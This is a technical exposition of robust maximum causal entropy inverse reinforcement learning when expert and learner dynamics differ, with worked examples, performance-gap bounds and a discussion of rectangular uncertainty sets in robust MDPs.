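# Robust maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning under uncertain transition dynamics

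## Background: inferring a reward from behaviour by maximum causal entropy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward, a number that measures how good each situation is, and computes behaviour that collects a lot of it. The inverse problem is useful when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify, and driving is a standard example.

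Suppose an engineer wants an autonomous car to learn from recordings of a skilled driver, but the driver was in a heavier car with weaker brakes. The driver leaves long gaps to the vehicle in front, perhaps out of preference, or perhaps because that car took longer to stop. Both explanations fit the recordings, but they imply different driving in the new car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) use a two-car case to motivate their work in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (the brakes are added here). They point out that almost all algorithms in the field assume the demonstrations come from the environment in which the learner trains. Their method drops that assumption and fits the reward while an adversary picks the dynamics from a set of plausible ones. Most of the method comes from an older one, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning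 (standard MCE IRL).

### States, policies and occupancy

The usual formal model of a world is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution P₀ over starting states, and transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. That chance depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A reward R(s) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 complete the model. A policy π(a|s) is a probability for each action in each state, and its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

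E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t) ]

The other quantity that matters all the way through is the state occupancy measure, the normalised discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

ρ(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

These shares add up to one, and the return equals Σ_s ρ(s)R(s) divided by 1−γ. So two policies with the same occupancy have the same return under every reward that depends only on the state, including the true reward, which nobody has written down. This is why a learner would want to match the expert's occupancy.

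However, matching doesn't determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any recording. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe the problem as underconstrained because many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, and some of them lead to different behaviour in states the expert never visited.

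MCE IRL narrows the choice by modelling the expert as someone who wants reward but also gets a bonus for randomising. The soft-optimal policy is the one that maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ]

where the second term is the entropy of the action choices. Three equations, the soft Bellman equations, pin it down:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

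Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the middle line with a maximum turns the first two lines into the ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal policy. In the softened version, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and every action has a positive probability. One can solve the equations by starting from any guess for V and applying the first two lines repeatedly until the values converge.

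The softness is useful in practice because people make mistakes, which a strictly optimal model treats as impossible. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy hovering flights of 100 time steps each as demonstrations. Maximum margin planning, a rival method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are optimal, produced a poor controller because no optimal trajectory matched the demonstrated features under any cost function. The controller they built from the maximum causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost function.

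### How the reward comes out of the matching problem

Standard MCE IRL doesn't start from a reward. It starts from a constrained problem about policies. Write ρ_π for the learner's occupancy and ρ_E for the expert's. Then:

maximise over π: E[ Σ_t γ^t ( −log π(a_t|s_t) ) ], subject to ρ_π = ρ_E

The method selects the least committed policy that matches the expert, meaning the one with the highest discounted causal entropy. "Causal" means that each action's entropy is conditioned only on what the agent could know when it acted, not on later states. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the transitions, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

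The standard way to handle the constraint is to attach a price to violating it. Give each state s a multiplier θ(s) and form the Lagrangian:

L(π,θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( −log π(a_t|s_t) ) ] + (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s θ(s) ( ρ_π(s) − ρ_E(s) )

Now hold θ fixed and look for the best π. The ρ_E part doesn't involve π, so it drops out of the search. The ρ_π part is the return of π if θ(s) were the reward in state s. What remains is entropy plus return, which is exactly the objective of the soft-optimal policy with R = θ. So the multipliers are the reward. (The factor 1/(1−γ) only changes the scale, and Viano and colleagues leave it out.)

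It remains to find the right θ. Define the dual function g(θ) as the largest value of L over all policies. A policy that satisfies the constraint makes the second term of L zero, so g(θ) can never fall below the answer to the original problem, and the sensible thing is to push it down as far as it will go. Its gradient turns out to be simple. The policy is already the best one for the current θ, so a tiny change in θ affects g only where θ appears explicitly, which leaves, up to the scale factor,

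gradient of g = ρ_π − ρ_E

The gradient of the dual with respect to θ is the learner's occupancy minus the expert's. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this difference from θ, which lowers the reward of states the learner visits more often than the expert does and raises the reward of states it visits less often. Ziebart and colleagues write the difference with the opposite sign because they maximise the likelihood of the data instead of minimising the dual.

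Duality works best for convex problems, but Gleave and Toyer note that this problem is not convex in general when the policy is the variable. The discounted visitation counts can be used as the variable instead. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) proves that causal entropy is concave in these counts, and the constraint that makes them match a valid policy (the flow into a state must balance the time spent there) is linear in them. For discounted problems without a time limit, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) proves that the dual and the original problem have the same value when the reward is linear in its parameters. The strong-duality argument of Ziebart and colleagues also needs some policy to satisfy the constraint. They remark that this follows naturally if the data and the model share the same dynamics, but the two-car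 case puts that assumption in doubt.

Their derivation covers tasks with a fixed number of steps. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, extended it to discounted problems with no end, the version Viano and colleagues build on. Their algorithms repeatedly solve the soft Bellman equations for the current θ, evaluate the resulting policy and take a gradient step. Under some assumptions this finds the optimal soft Bellman policy, and they compared three variants on a queueing problem inspired by air traffic management. Later work usually restricts the search to stationary policies, which don't change with time. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) does so on the grounds that such policies are enough for optimality in a discounted Markov decision process. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement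 Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the same Lagrangian and soft Bellman steps as the original derivation, applied to large populations of interacting agents.

### One gradient step with numbers

A made-up example with two states illustrates the loop and is small enough to check by hand. In either state, the agent can aim for state 1 or state 2, and it always lands where it aims. It starts in state 1, and γ = 0.9. The expert's occupancy is 0.3 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2.

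Start with θ = (0, 0). Both actions are then equally good, so the soft-optimal policy aims for each state half the time. The learner can only be in state 2 after the first step, so its occupancy there is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for state 1. The gradient is

(0.55 − 0.30, 0.45 − 0.70) = (0.25, −0.25)

and a step of size 1 gives θ = (−0.25, 0.25). With this reward the soft Bellman equations make V larger by 0.5 in state 2 than in state 1. The discount turns that into an advantage of 0.45 for aiming at state 2, and the probability of doing so rises to 1/(1 + e^(−0.45)), about 0.61. The learner's occupancy of state 2 goes from 0.45 to about 0.55. That is some way towards 0.7, and further steps close the rest of the gap. They stop when the agent aims for state 2 with probability 7/9, which requires the two rewards to differ by about 1.39.

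The policy here depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant to both does not change the policy, so some ambiguity remains in the inferred reward.

In the example, many policies produce the occupancy (0.3, 0.7). One always aims for state 2 from state 1 and does so about 68% of the time from state 2. Maximizing causal entropy selects the only one that aims for state 2 with probability 7/9 from both states. However, no finite θ reproduces the occupancy (0.1, 0.9) of an expert who always aims for state 2, because a soft-optimal policy always gives the other action positive probability. Ziebart and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every action has positive probability, and suggest letting the constraint hold only approximately where that assumption fails.

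### Protection against unknown behaviour in a known world

Ziebart and colleagues proved that choosing the least committed policy guards against the worst case. Suppose someone predicts the expert's actions and is scored by log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the action the expert took. The expert's true policy could be any policy that agrees with the observed averages. The maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case expected loss over these policies of any prediction. Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, gives the same justification for being as uncertain as the data allow.

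This follows from the soft Bellman equations, in which the log-probability of an action is Q − V. When these terms are added along a trajectory, the values of successive states cancel, leaving only the value of the starting state and the total reward under θ. The observed occupancy fixes that total, so the predictor has the same expected log loss against every expert who matches the data. Any other prediction does worse when the expert follows the soft-optimal policy, which also matches the data.

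In the two-state world, the amount is a discounted average of about 0.53 natural-log units per step, whichever matching policy the expert follows. If the other matching policy, which always aims for state 2 from state 1, is used as the prediction, the loss becomes infinite as soon as the expert chooses to remain in state 1.

But the cancelling works only if the demonstrated transitions follow the same T used in the equations, which the theorem assumes by requiring that the states come from a known distribution. Suppose instead that in the expert's world, aiming for state 1 fails half the time and lands the agent in state 2. An occupancy of 0.7 in state 2 now means that the expert aimed for it in only 5/9 of the steps, because some of the arrivals were accidental. The loss of the same fitted policy is then about 0.81, well above the supposed worst case of 0.53.

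The same condition matters when MCE IRL is treated as maximum likelihood estimation. Gleave and Toyer show that, for linear rewards, gradient descent on the dual is equivalent to gradient ascent on the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Their proof uses the same cancellation and explicitly assumes that the demonstrator acts in the same Markov decision process.

The theorem does not cover unknown dynamics, so none of this is a flaw in it. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the approach as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* treats the opposite problem, in which the policy is known and the dynamics are not. In the two-car case, both the driver's aims and the driver's car are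 unknown.

### What the learner knows

Viano and colleagues set up their problem with two Markov decision processes that share states, actions, discount factor, starting distribution and true reward, and differ only in their transition probabilities. The expert acts under the expert dynamics T^E and knows the true reward. The learner acts under the learner dynamics T^L, which it knows, but it does not know the true reward or T^E.

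The learner gets one batch of demonstration data from the expert's environment, summarised as the occupancy ρ_E. It can't request more demonstrations or try out a policy there. This is stricter than in some related work, such as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner can train in the expert's environment and encounters different dynamics only at test time. The theory treats ρ_E as exact, though Viano and colleagues say that standard concentration inequalities would extend it to estimates from a finite sample.

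Viano and colleagues deliberately use data that record states but not actions, and a reward that depends only on the state. The pedal pressure that stops one car in time may be wrong for the other, so a reward for pressing the pedal in a particular way would treat a fact about the first car as something the driver wanted. A reward for stopping short of the junction avoids this problem. But where the first car spent its time still depended on its brakes as well as its driver, so a learner that matches ρ_E under T^L can lose true return.

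## What a difference in dynamics costs the standard method

A learner that matches the expert's state occupancy earns the expert's return under any state-only reward. If the expert worked in a harsher environment, that return may be much less than the learner could have earned in its own. Viano and colleagues measure the loss against an ideal learner, which runs the same method on demonstrations from an expert who acts optimally in the learner's environment. The performance gap is the ideal learner's true return minus that of the learner with mismatched demonstrations.

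### A world with three states

The loss is easy to compute in a small example from the same paper. The world M(ε) has a start state with reward 0, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward −1. From the start, action a1 leads to the good state with probability 1−ε and to the bad state with probability ε. Action a2 always leads to the bad state. Once the agent reaches the good or the bad state, it stays there and collects that state's reward at every step.

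Always taking a1 is the best policy, and its return is

γ(1−2ε)/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, this equals 9 when ε = 0 and 5.4 when ε = 0.2. Suppose the learner acts in M(0), where a1 never fails, and the expert acts in M(0.2), where a1 fails with probability 0.2. The expert's occupancy is 0.1 in the start state, 0.72 in the good state and 0.18 in the bad state.

### Why the reward leaves out the actions

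It might seem natural to match what the expert did as well as where the expert went. The quantity to match would be the state-action occupancy ρ(s,a), which is ρ(s) multiplied by π(a|s). Dividing it by ρ(s) gives back the policy in every state the expert visited, so a learner with the expert's state-action occupancy must be following the expert's policy. But it must also arrive in each state as often as the expert did, and its arrivals depend on its own dynamics. Every state-action occupancy satisfies a balance equation:

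ρ(s′) = (1−γ)P₀(s′) + γ Σ_s,a ρ(s,a) T(s′|s,a)

The expert's numbers satisfy this with T = T^E. For the learner to have the same numbers, they must satisfy it with T = T^L too, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

Σ_s,a ρ_E(s,a) ( T^L(s′|s,a) − T^E(s′|s,a) ) = 0 for every s′

That happens if the two worlds differ only in actions the expert never took, or if the differences cancel out. Otherwise no policy satisfies the constraint. In the three-state case, the learner would have to take a1 every time, which puts it in the good state 90% of the time, but the expert was there only 72% of the time.

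If the learner matches states alone, it can choose different actions to make up for the different dynamics. Copying the expert's actions would do better in this example, but only because a1 happens to be the best action in both worlds. Suppose instead that a2 led to the good state and a1 to the bad one in the expert's world, with no failures in either world. The expert would always take a2. A learner that copied this would go to the bad state and earn −9, while a learner that matched the expert's states would take a1 and earn 9.

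Viano and colleagues leave actions out of the reward for the same reason. The reward then can't represent preferences about actions, such as a driver's wish to save fuel, unless the state records the effects of those actions.

### Accidents that look like choices

In the original pair of worlds, a learner that matches the expert's states must reach the good state 80% of the time when it leaves the start. Since a1 never fails in the learner's world, it must deliberately take a2 the other 20% of the time. Its return is 5.4, which is 3.6 less than the ideal learner's return of 9. (Strictly speaking, 9 is a limit, because no finite reward makes a soft-optimal policy take a1 every time.)

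The expert never wanted to be in the bad state, but standard MCE IRL cannot represent this because, under T^L, an agent gets there only by choosing to. For the soft-optimal policy to take a1 80% of the time, the inferred reward must make the good state worth only about 0.154 more than the bad one, whereas the true difference is 2.

### A general bound on the gap

Theorem 1 of Viano and colleagues limits how large such a gap can be in any finite world. The dynamics distance d is the largest ℓ1 distance between T^L(·|s,a) and T^E(·|s,a) over all state-action pairs. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability, so it is twice the probability that has moved from some next states to others. Write |R|max for the largest absolute value of the true reward. For an optimal expert,

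performance gap ≤ γ |R|max d / (1−γ)²

They derive this from the optimality conditions of the matching problem and an earlier theorem on value differences. It can also be shown directly. The ideal learner has the occupancy of an optimal policy in the learner's world, so its return is the highest possible there. The mismatched learner has the expert's occupancy, so its return equals the expert's return in the expert's world. The gap is therefore the difference between the best possible returns in the two worlds.

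The policy that is best in the learner's world can't achieve a higher return in the expert's world than the expert did, so replacing the expert's return with this policy's return there can't make the difference smaller. We then only need to bound the difference between this one policy's returns under the two sets of dynamics.

At each step, at most d/2 of the probability goes to different next states. Every state's value lies between −|R|max/(1−γ) and |R|max/(1−γ), so one such shift changes the value by at most d|R|max/(1−γ). This change is discounted by γ because it occurs one step later, and since the same shift can recur at every later step, the total gains another factor of 1/(1−γ). Multiplying these terms gives the theorem's bound.

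This last argument is a standard result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to study exploration. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the lemma's bound on the loss from an error in the transitions grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter.

### How much the bound says

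In the three-state case d is 0.4, because a1's probabilities are (1, 0) in one world and (0.8, 0.2) in the other. With γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the bound is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.01 = 36. But every return lies between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20 and the theorem adds nothing. Both learners also start in the same distribution of states and so earn the same reward at the first step, which lowers the largest possible gap to 18. The theorem is therefore informative only when d is below 2(1−γ), which is 0.2 here and would be 0.02 with γ = 0.99.

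*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof adds up errors over time as if the model misplaced the same share of probability at each step, regardless of how much is left to misplace. At d = 0.4 that share is 20%, so the total reaches 100% after five steps and keeps growing. The paper instead tracks the overlap between the two distributions over states. At least 80% of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the distributions still share at least 0.8^t of their probability.

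Their bound is for rewards between 0 and 1. Rescaled to rewards between −|R|max and |R|max, and with the true reward the same in both worlds, it becomes

gap ≤ γ |R|max d / ( (1−γ)(1−γ+γd/2) )

The only change from Theorem 1 is the extra γd/2 in one of the two factors. At d = 0.4 the result is about 12.9 instead of 36, and it never exceeds the cap of 18. The extra term disappears as d shrinks, which fits Lobel and Parr's proof that the older lemma is the best possible linear approximation when the errors are close to zero.

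### Whether the bound is tight

Viano and colleagues call their upper bound "tight" in the abstract, and they use the three-state MDP to support this. The gap there is

γ |R|max d / (1−γ)

which at d = 0.4 is the 3.6 found above. It grows in proportion to d, as the bound does. However, it is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. So the example establishes that the dependence on d is right and leaves open whether the dependence on the horizon is.

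The factor is missing because the dynamics in the example matter only once, when the agent leaves the start, and after that it is stuck. The bound allows for a mismatch at every step. Lobel and Parr prove that their own bound is tight using a two-state world with such a mismatch. In one model the agent collects a reward of 1 forever, while in the other it has a fixed probability per step of moving to a state with reward 0.

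Their example concerns a single policy in two models, but adding a second action makes it a case of inverse reinforcement learning. The agent starts in the good state, where a1 means stay and a2 means move permanently to the bad state. The reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state. In the learner's world both actions always work. In the expert's world a1 fails with probability d/2 at each step and drops the agent into the bad state. The expert always tries to stay, but the learner sees an agent that eventually ended up in the bad state, and can match that only by taking a2 with probability d/2 at each step. At d = 0.4 the learner's return is about −2.9, compared with 10 for the ideal learner.

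The gap in this leaking world equals the rescaled bound, so the bound is tight for standard MCE IRL when the expert is optimal and the learner can match the expert's occupancy. The values below use γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1.

| Dynamics distance d | Gap in the three-state MDP | Gap in the leaking world | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 12.9 | 36 |
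| 2 | 18 | 18 | 180 |

So Theorem 1 is nearly exact for small mismatches in the worst kind of world, and it is fair to call it "tight" there. Viano and colleagues also suggest using it for small mismatches. If a learner first builds a simulator of the expert's environment and then matches the expert inside it, the theorem indicates how accurate the simulator must be. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 in these units, d must be no more than about 0.011, which means the simulator can misplace at most about half a percent of the probability for any action in any state. The sharper bound raises the limit on d only to about 0.012.

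For a particular pair of worlds, d can still be a poor guide to the gap. With the crossed controls, d takes its maximum value of 2 and the gap is zero. d can also be large and the gap zero when two worlds differ only in a state nobody reaches, because d is a maximum over all state-action pairs, regardless of how often they are visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a second version of the simulation lemma that measures the model's error on the data-collecting policy's distribution, but needs an additional term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the data-collecting one. Here the learner can't compute either error, because it doesn't know T^E.

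### Experts who are only soft-optimal

The argument for Theorem 1 needs an expert who gets the highest possible return. A soft-optimal expert gives some of it up for randomness, and then another policy may do better in the expert's world, so the replacement step fails. To handle this case Viano and colleagues first ask how far apart two soft-optimal policies can be when they have the same reward but different dynamics. Let d_pol be the largest ℓ1 distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Lemma 1 states that

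d_pol ≤ 2 min{ κ√d / (1−γ), κ²d / (1−γ)² }

κ² = γ max{ Rmax + log|A|, −log|A| − Rmin }

Here |A| is the number of actions, and Rmin and Rmax are the bounds on the reward that both policies optimise. The maximum in κ² comes from the bound on the soft value function V, whose absolute value is at most this maximum divided by 1−γ. By the soft Bellman equations, a change of d in the dynamics changes each Q(s,a) by at most κ²d/(1−γ)². The log-probability of an action is Q − V, so it changes by at most twice that. Viano and colleagues convert such a bound into a distance between policies using the KL divergence, which is the expected difference in log-probability.

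The second term inside the minimum is the square of the first. Two policies can never be more than 2 apart, so the lemma is informative only when both terms are below 1. The squared term is then smaller, so the square-root term never helps. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, κ² is about 1.52 and the lemma becomes informative when d falls below roughly 0.0066. At d = 0.4 the square-root term is smaller, but it only bounds the distance by about 15.6.

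The actual distance in the three-state MDP is tiny. An agent that knows the true reward and acts soft-optimally takes a1 with probability at least 0.999999, whether ε is 0 or 0.2, because the good state is worth so much more than the bad one in the long run. The change in dynamics hardly affects what the agent does, but it does affect which states the agent ends up in.

For a soft-optimal expert, the gap then splits into two parts, one from running the expert's policy under different dynamics and one from the difference between that policy and the soft-optimal policy under the learner's dynamics. The simulation lemma bounds the first part. A change of policy affects a state-only reward only through later states, so the second part is at most γ|R|max d_pol/(1−γ)². Lemma 1 bounds d_pol, and where that bound is informative, substituting it gives a term that grows with the fourth power of the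 horizon. The combined guarantee is therefore far weaker than Theorem 1, although soft-optimal experts may lose no more in practice.

### When no policy matches the expert

All of this assumes that the learner can match the expert's occupancy. When both act in the same world, the expert's own policy does so. Under different dynamics there may be no such policy, and Theorem 2 of Viano and colleagues is meant to tell when there is one. It treats the probabilities π(a|s) as unknowns in a system of linear equations:

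γ Σ_s ρ_E(s) Σ_a T^L(s′|s,a) π(a|s) = ρ_E(s′) − (1−γ)P₀(s′) for every s′

Σ_a π(a|s) = 1 for every s

The first line is the balance equation with the expert's occupancy substituted in, and the second makes the probabilities in each state add up to one. A linear system has a solution exactly when adding the right-hand side to the coefficient matrix as an extra column doesn't raise the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent rows). According to the theorem, a matching policy exists if and only if this system meets that condition.

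The theorem can be tested by swapping the two worlds. Put the learner in M(0.2), where a1 sometimes fails, and the expert in M(0), where it never does. The expert is in the start state 10% of the time and in the good state for the other 90%. The equation for the good state becomes

0.9 × ( 0.1 × 0.8 × π(a1|start) + 0.9 ) = 0.9

which gives π(a1|start) = 1.25, and so π(a2|start) = −0.25. These numbers satisfy every equation in the system, including the one for the bad state, so the rank condition holds. But they are not probabilities, and no policy matches this expert. The rank condition is necessary and not sufficient, because the system leaves out the requirement that every π(a|s) be at least zero. Linear programming can check the system with that requirement added.

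Comparing returns shows more quickly that this match is impossible. The expert's return is 9, no policy in the learner's world can achieve more than 5.4, and equal occupancies would give equal returns. An exact match therefore requires that, for every reward on states, the expert's return be no higher than the best return available to the learner. This condition is also sufficient, because the occupancies a learner can achieve form a closed convex set, and for any occupancy outside that set, some reward gives it a higher return than every occupancy in the set.

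The matrix as printed in the main text has two smaller problems. First, its balance equations omit the factor γ, which the appendix includes. Without γ the system never has a solution, because summing the balance equations over all states gives 1 on the left and γ on the right. Second, for problems with more than one action, Corollary 1 offers the simpler sufficient condition that the matrix has full rank, which is never true. The sum of the balance rows is always a weighted sum of the rows that make the probabilities add up to one, so at least one row is redundant. A rank of one less than the number of rows would be enough to solve the equations, though again the solution might contain negative numbers.

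These points also matter for the robust method, because Viano and colleagues rely on Theorem 2 to argue that it has no duality gap. However, a learner that fails to match the expert can still perform well. In the swapped worlds, the learner can spend at most 72% of its time in the good state, compared with the expert's 90%. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising the reward of that state without converging to a finite value. Meanwhile, the policy approaches always taking a1, which earns 5.4, the most possible in this world.

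### Carrying a reward from one world to another

Before turning to the robust strategy, Viano and colleagues consider whether the learner should infer the reward in another world, closer to the expert's, and then use it in its own. They start with a class of worlds that contains both the learner's and the expert's and in which an exact match always exists. The learner picks a training world M^train from this class, runs standard MCE IRL there on the expert's occupancy, and keeps the reward θ^train. It then computes either the soft-optimal or the ordinary optimal policy for that reward in its own world.

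This can work well. Suppose the expert is in M(0.2) and the learner in M(0), as before, and the training world is M(0.1). In the training world, a policy must take a1 in 8/9 of cases to match the expert, because the remaining visits to the bad state are accidents. The good state must then be worth about 0.257 more than the bad one, compared with 0.154 for direct matching. With this reward, the soft-optimal policy in the learner's world takes a1 about 91% of the time and earns about 7.4, up from 5.4. If the training world is the expert's own, the inferred difference in reward grows without limit and the return approaches 9. If it is harsher than the expert's, say M(0.3), no policy can match the expert and the assumption about the class fails.

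Theorem 6 uses Lemma 1 to bound the gap between the ideal learner and the policy trained on the transferred reward. For a soft-optimal policy, the tools above lead to a bound of this kind in three steps. The ideal learner's return differs from the expert's by at most Theorem 1's bound. The policy found in the training world has the expert's return there, and moving it to the learner's world costs at most another simulation-lemma term. The policy that the learner finally uses was computed for the same reward but different dynamics, which is the situation in Lemma 1. Altogether,

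gap ≤ ( γ|R|max / (1−γ)² ) × ( d(T^L,T^E) + d(T^L,T^train) + d_pol )

where Lemma 1 limits d_pol and the κ in it depends on θ^train. In the halfway example Lemma 1 is uninformative, so d_pol can only be set to its maximum of 2. The bound is then 90 × 2.6 = 234, and the actual gap is about 1.6. Since the expression consists of Theorem 1's bound plus two terms that can't be negative, it can never show that transferring a reward is better than matching directly, even in cases like this one where it is.

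A learner that follows the ordinary optimal policy for the inferred reward depends entirely on that reward ranking the states correctly. Even the reward from direct matching in M(0) ranks the good state above the bad one, so this learner always takes a1 and earns the full 9. The ranking is still right if a1 fails 49% of the time in the expert's world. At 51%, the expert is in the bad state more often than in the good one, the inferred reward changes sign, and the learner earns −9 instead of 9. The soft-optimal learner still matches the expert's occupancy, so its earnings only fall from 0.18 to −0.18.

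Theorem 1 bounds the return lost by matching the expert but not the error in the reward, and the bound no longer applies to a policy that optimises a wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the assumed relation between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They are mainly concerned that people are not really optimal or soft-optimal, but a learner with the wrong transition probabilities also assumes the wrong relation between the expert's preferences and behaviour.

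Viano and colleagues argue against relying on transfer because it needs access to several environments and the learner can't tell which one is close to the expert's. Different training environments yield different rewards, and each reward reproduces the same demonstrations in the environment where the learner inferred it, so the learner can't use the demonstrations to choose between them. Viano and colleagues propose instead that the learner act only in M^L and learn a policy that is robust across the whole class.

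## The uncertainty set: which dynamics the adversary may choose

To learn a policy that is robust across a class of transition dynamics, the learner first needs a precise description of that class, called the uncertainty set, from which the adversary chooses. The set should contain the expert dynamics T^E, because the policy is only protected against dynamics in the set. It also needs a shape that makes the worst case computable.

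### Planning against the worst case

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition function of an ordinary one with a set 𝒯. The value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the set, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest such value:

max over π, min over T in 𝒯: E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t) ]

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the theory for planners who estimate transition probabilities from data, because the best policy for the estimates can be very sensitive to errors in them. The motive here is slightly different, because only the expert's dynamics are uncertain. Viano and colleagues treat T^E as a perturbed version of T^L, so they centre the set on T^L.

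If the uncertainty set can have any shape, even the adversary's half of the problem is hard. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows this with an example in which the planner has nothing to decide. The states form a network, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the start state and 0 elsewhere. The adversary decides where each state leads, using only the links of the network, and the transition probabilities into each state must add up to one. It wants to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible, so it would do best with a route that visits every other state once before returning. Deciding whether a network has such a route is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard (nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all large networks). The adversary's problem is hard because the condition on incoming probabilities ties its choice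 in one state to its choices in all the others.

### Why independent choices make it tractable

A rectangular set has no such ties. In the (s,a)-rectangular version, each state-action pair has its own set 𝒫(s,a) of allowed next-state distributions, and a choice for one pair never restricts the choice for another. (In an ordinary rectangle, likewise, the range of y is the same for every x.) The worst-case values then satisfy a robust Bellman equation:

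V(s) = R(s) + γ max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′)

Given V, independence makes the inner minimum a separate small problem for each state-action pair. Otherwise, the worst distribution for one pair might rule out the worst one for another, and the adversary would have to consider all the states at once. Grand-Clément shows that, under independence, the adversary's problem against a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the actions are the allowed distributions and the reward is minus the agent's.

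Repeated substitution solves this equation, as it does the soft Bellman equations. If two guesses for V differ by at most δ in every state, their expectations under the same transition probabilities also differ by at most δ. Taking a minimum and then a maximum can't enlarge the difference, and the discount reduces it to at most γδ. Iyengar proves that the iterations therefore converge to a single solution, which is the best worst-case value.

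In this equation the adversary moves last. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) likewise describes (s,a)-rectangularity as letting the adversary see the chosen action before it selects the transition. An s-rectangular set gives the adversary less freedom, because it contains joint choices for all the actions in a state and the adversary must choose one before it sees which action the agent takes.

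In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads from the start to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent returns to the start one step later either way. The planner doesn't know which action leads to which state. If the adversary must fix the assignment in advance, tossing a coin gets the agent to the good state half the time. An (s,a)-rectangular set that allows each action to be the bad one must also allow both to be bad at once, and then the agent never reaches the good state.

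The best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with the proof that some stationary policy is optimal if the set is also compact and convex. Convexity is necessary for this result. If the example's set contains only the two pure assignments, the agent can learn from its first trip which one it faces and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this earns at least 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy. A convex set also contains the even mixture of the two assignments, under which both actions are equally good and the agent has nothing useful to learn.

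A rectangular adversary may also change its choice each time a state-action pair is visited, although the real dynamics, such as how the expert's car brakes, presumably stay fixed. Iyengar proves that a stationary policy has the same value against an adversary that must choose once and keep that choice, because a choice that is worst on one visit is still worst on the next.

Assuming independence between states has a greater drawback, because it makes the learner prepare for dynamics that no real car could have. Weak brakes are dangerous behind a stationary lorry, and very strong brakes may be dangerous with a lorry close behind. A real car has the same brakes in both states, but a rectangular adversary can choose whichever brakes are worse in each.

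### What each kind of set lets the adversary do

Most rectangular sets consist of all the distributions close to a central one, here T^L(·|s,a), but they define "close" differently. These definitions differ most when a transition is possible in one world and impossible in the other.

An ℓ1 ball of radius r contains every distribution within ℓ1 distance r of its centre, so the adversary can move up to r/2 of the probability mass to any states. It does the most harm by taking r/2 from the most valuable next states, starting with the best, and giving it to the least valuable state in the entire state space. It can add transitions that are impossible in the learner's environment and remove unlikely ones.

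Sets based on the KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), are more restrictive. The divergence is not symmetric, and Nilim and El Ghaoui use it in both directions in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Their relative-entropy set limits D(p‖T^L), where p is the adversary's choice. This is infinite if p gives any probability to a next state that has zero probability under T^L, so the adversary can't add transitions, though it can remove some if the limit is loose enough. Their likelihood set limits D(T^L‖p) instead, which allows the adversary to add transitions but not to remove any, because removing one makes the divergence infinite.

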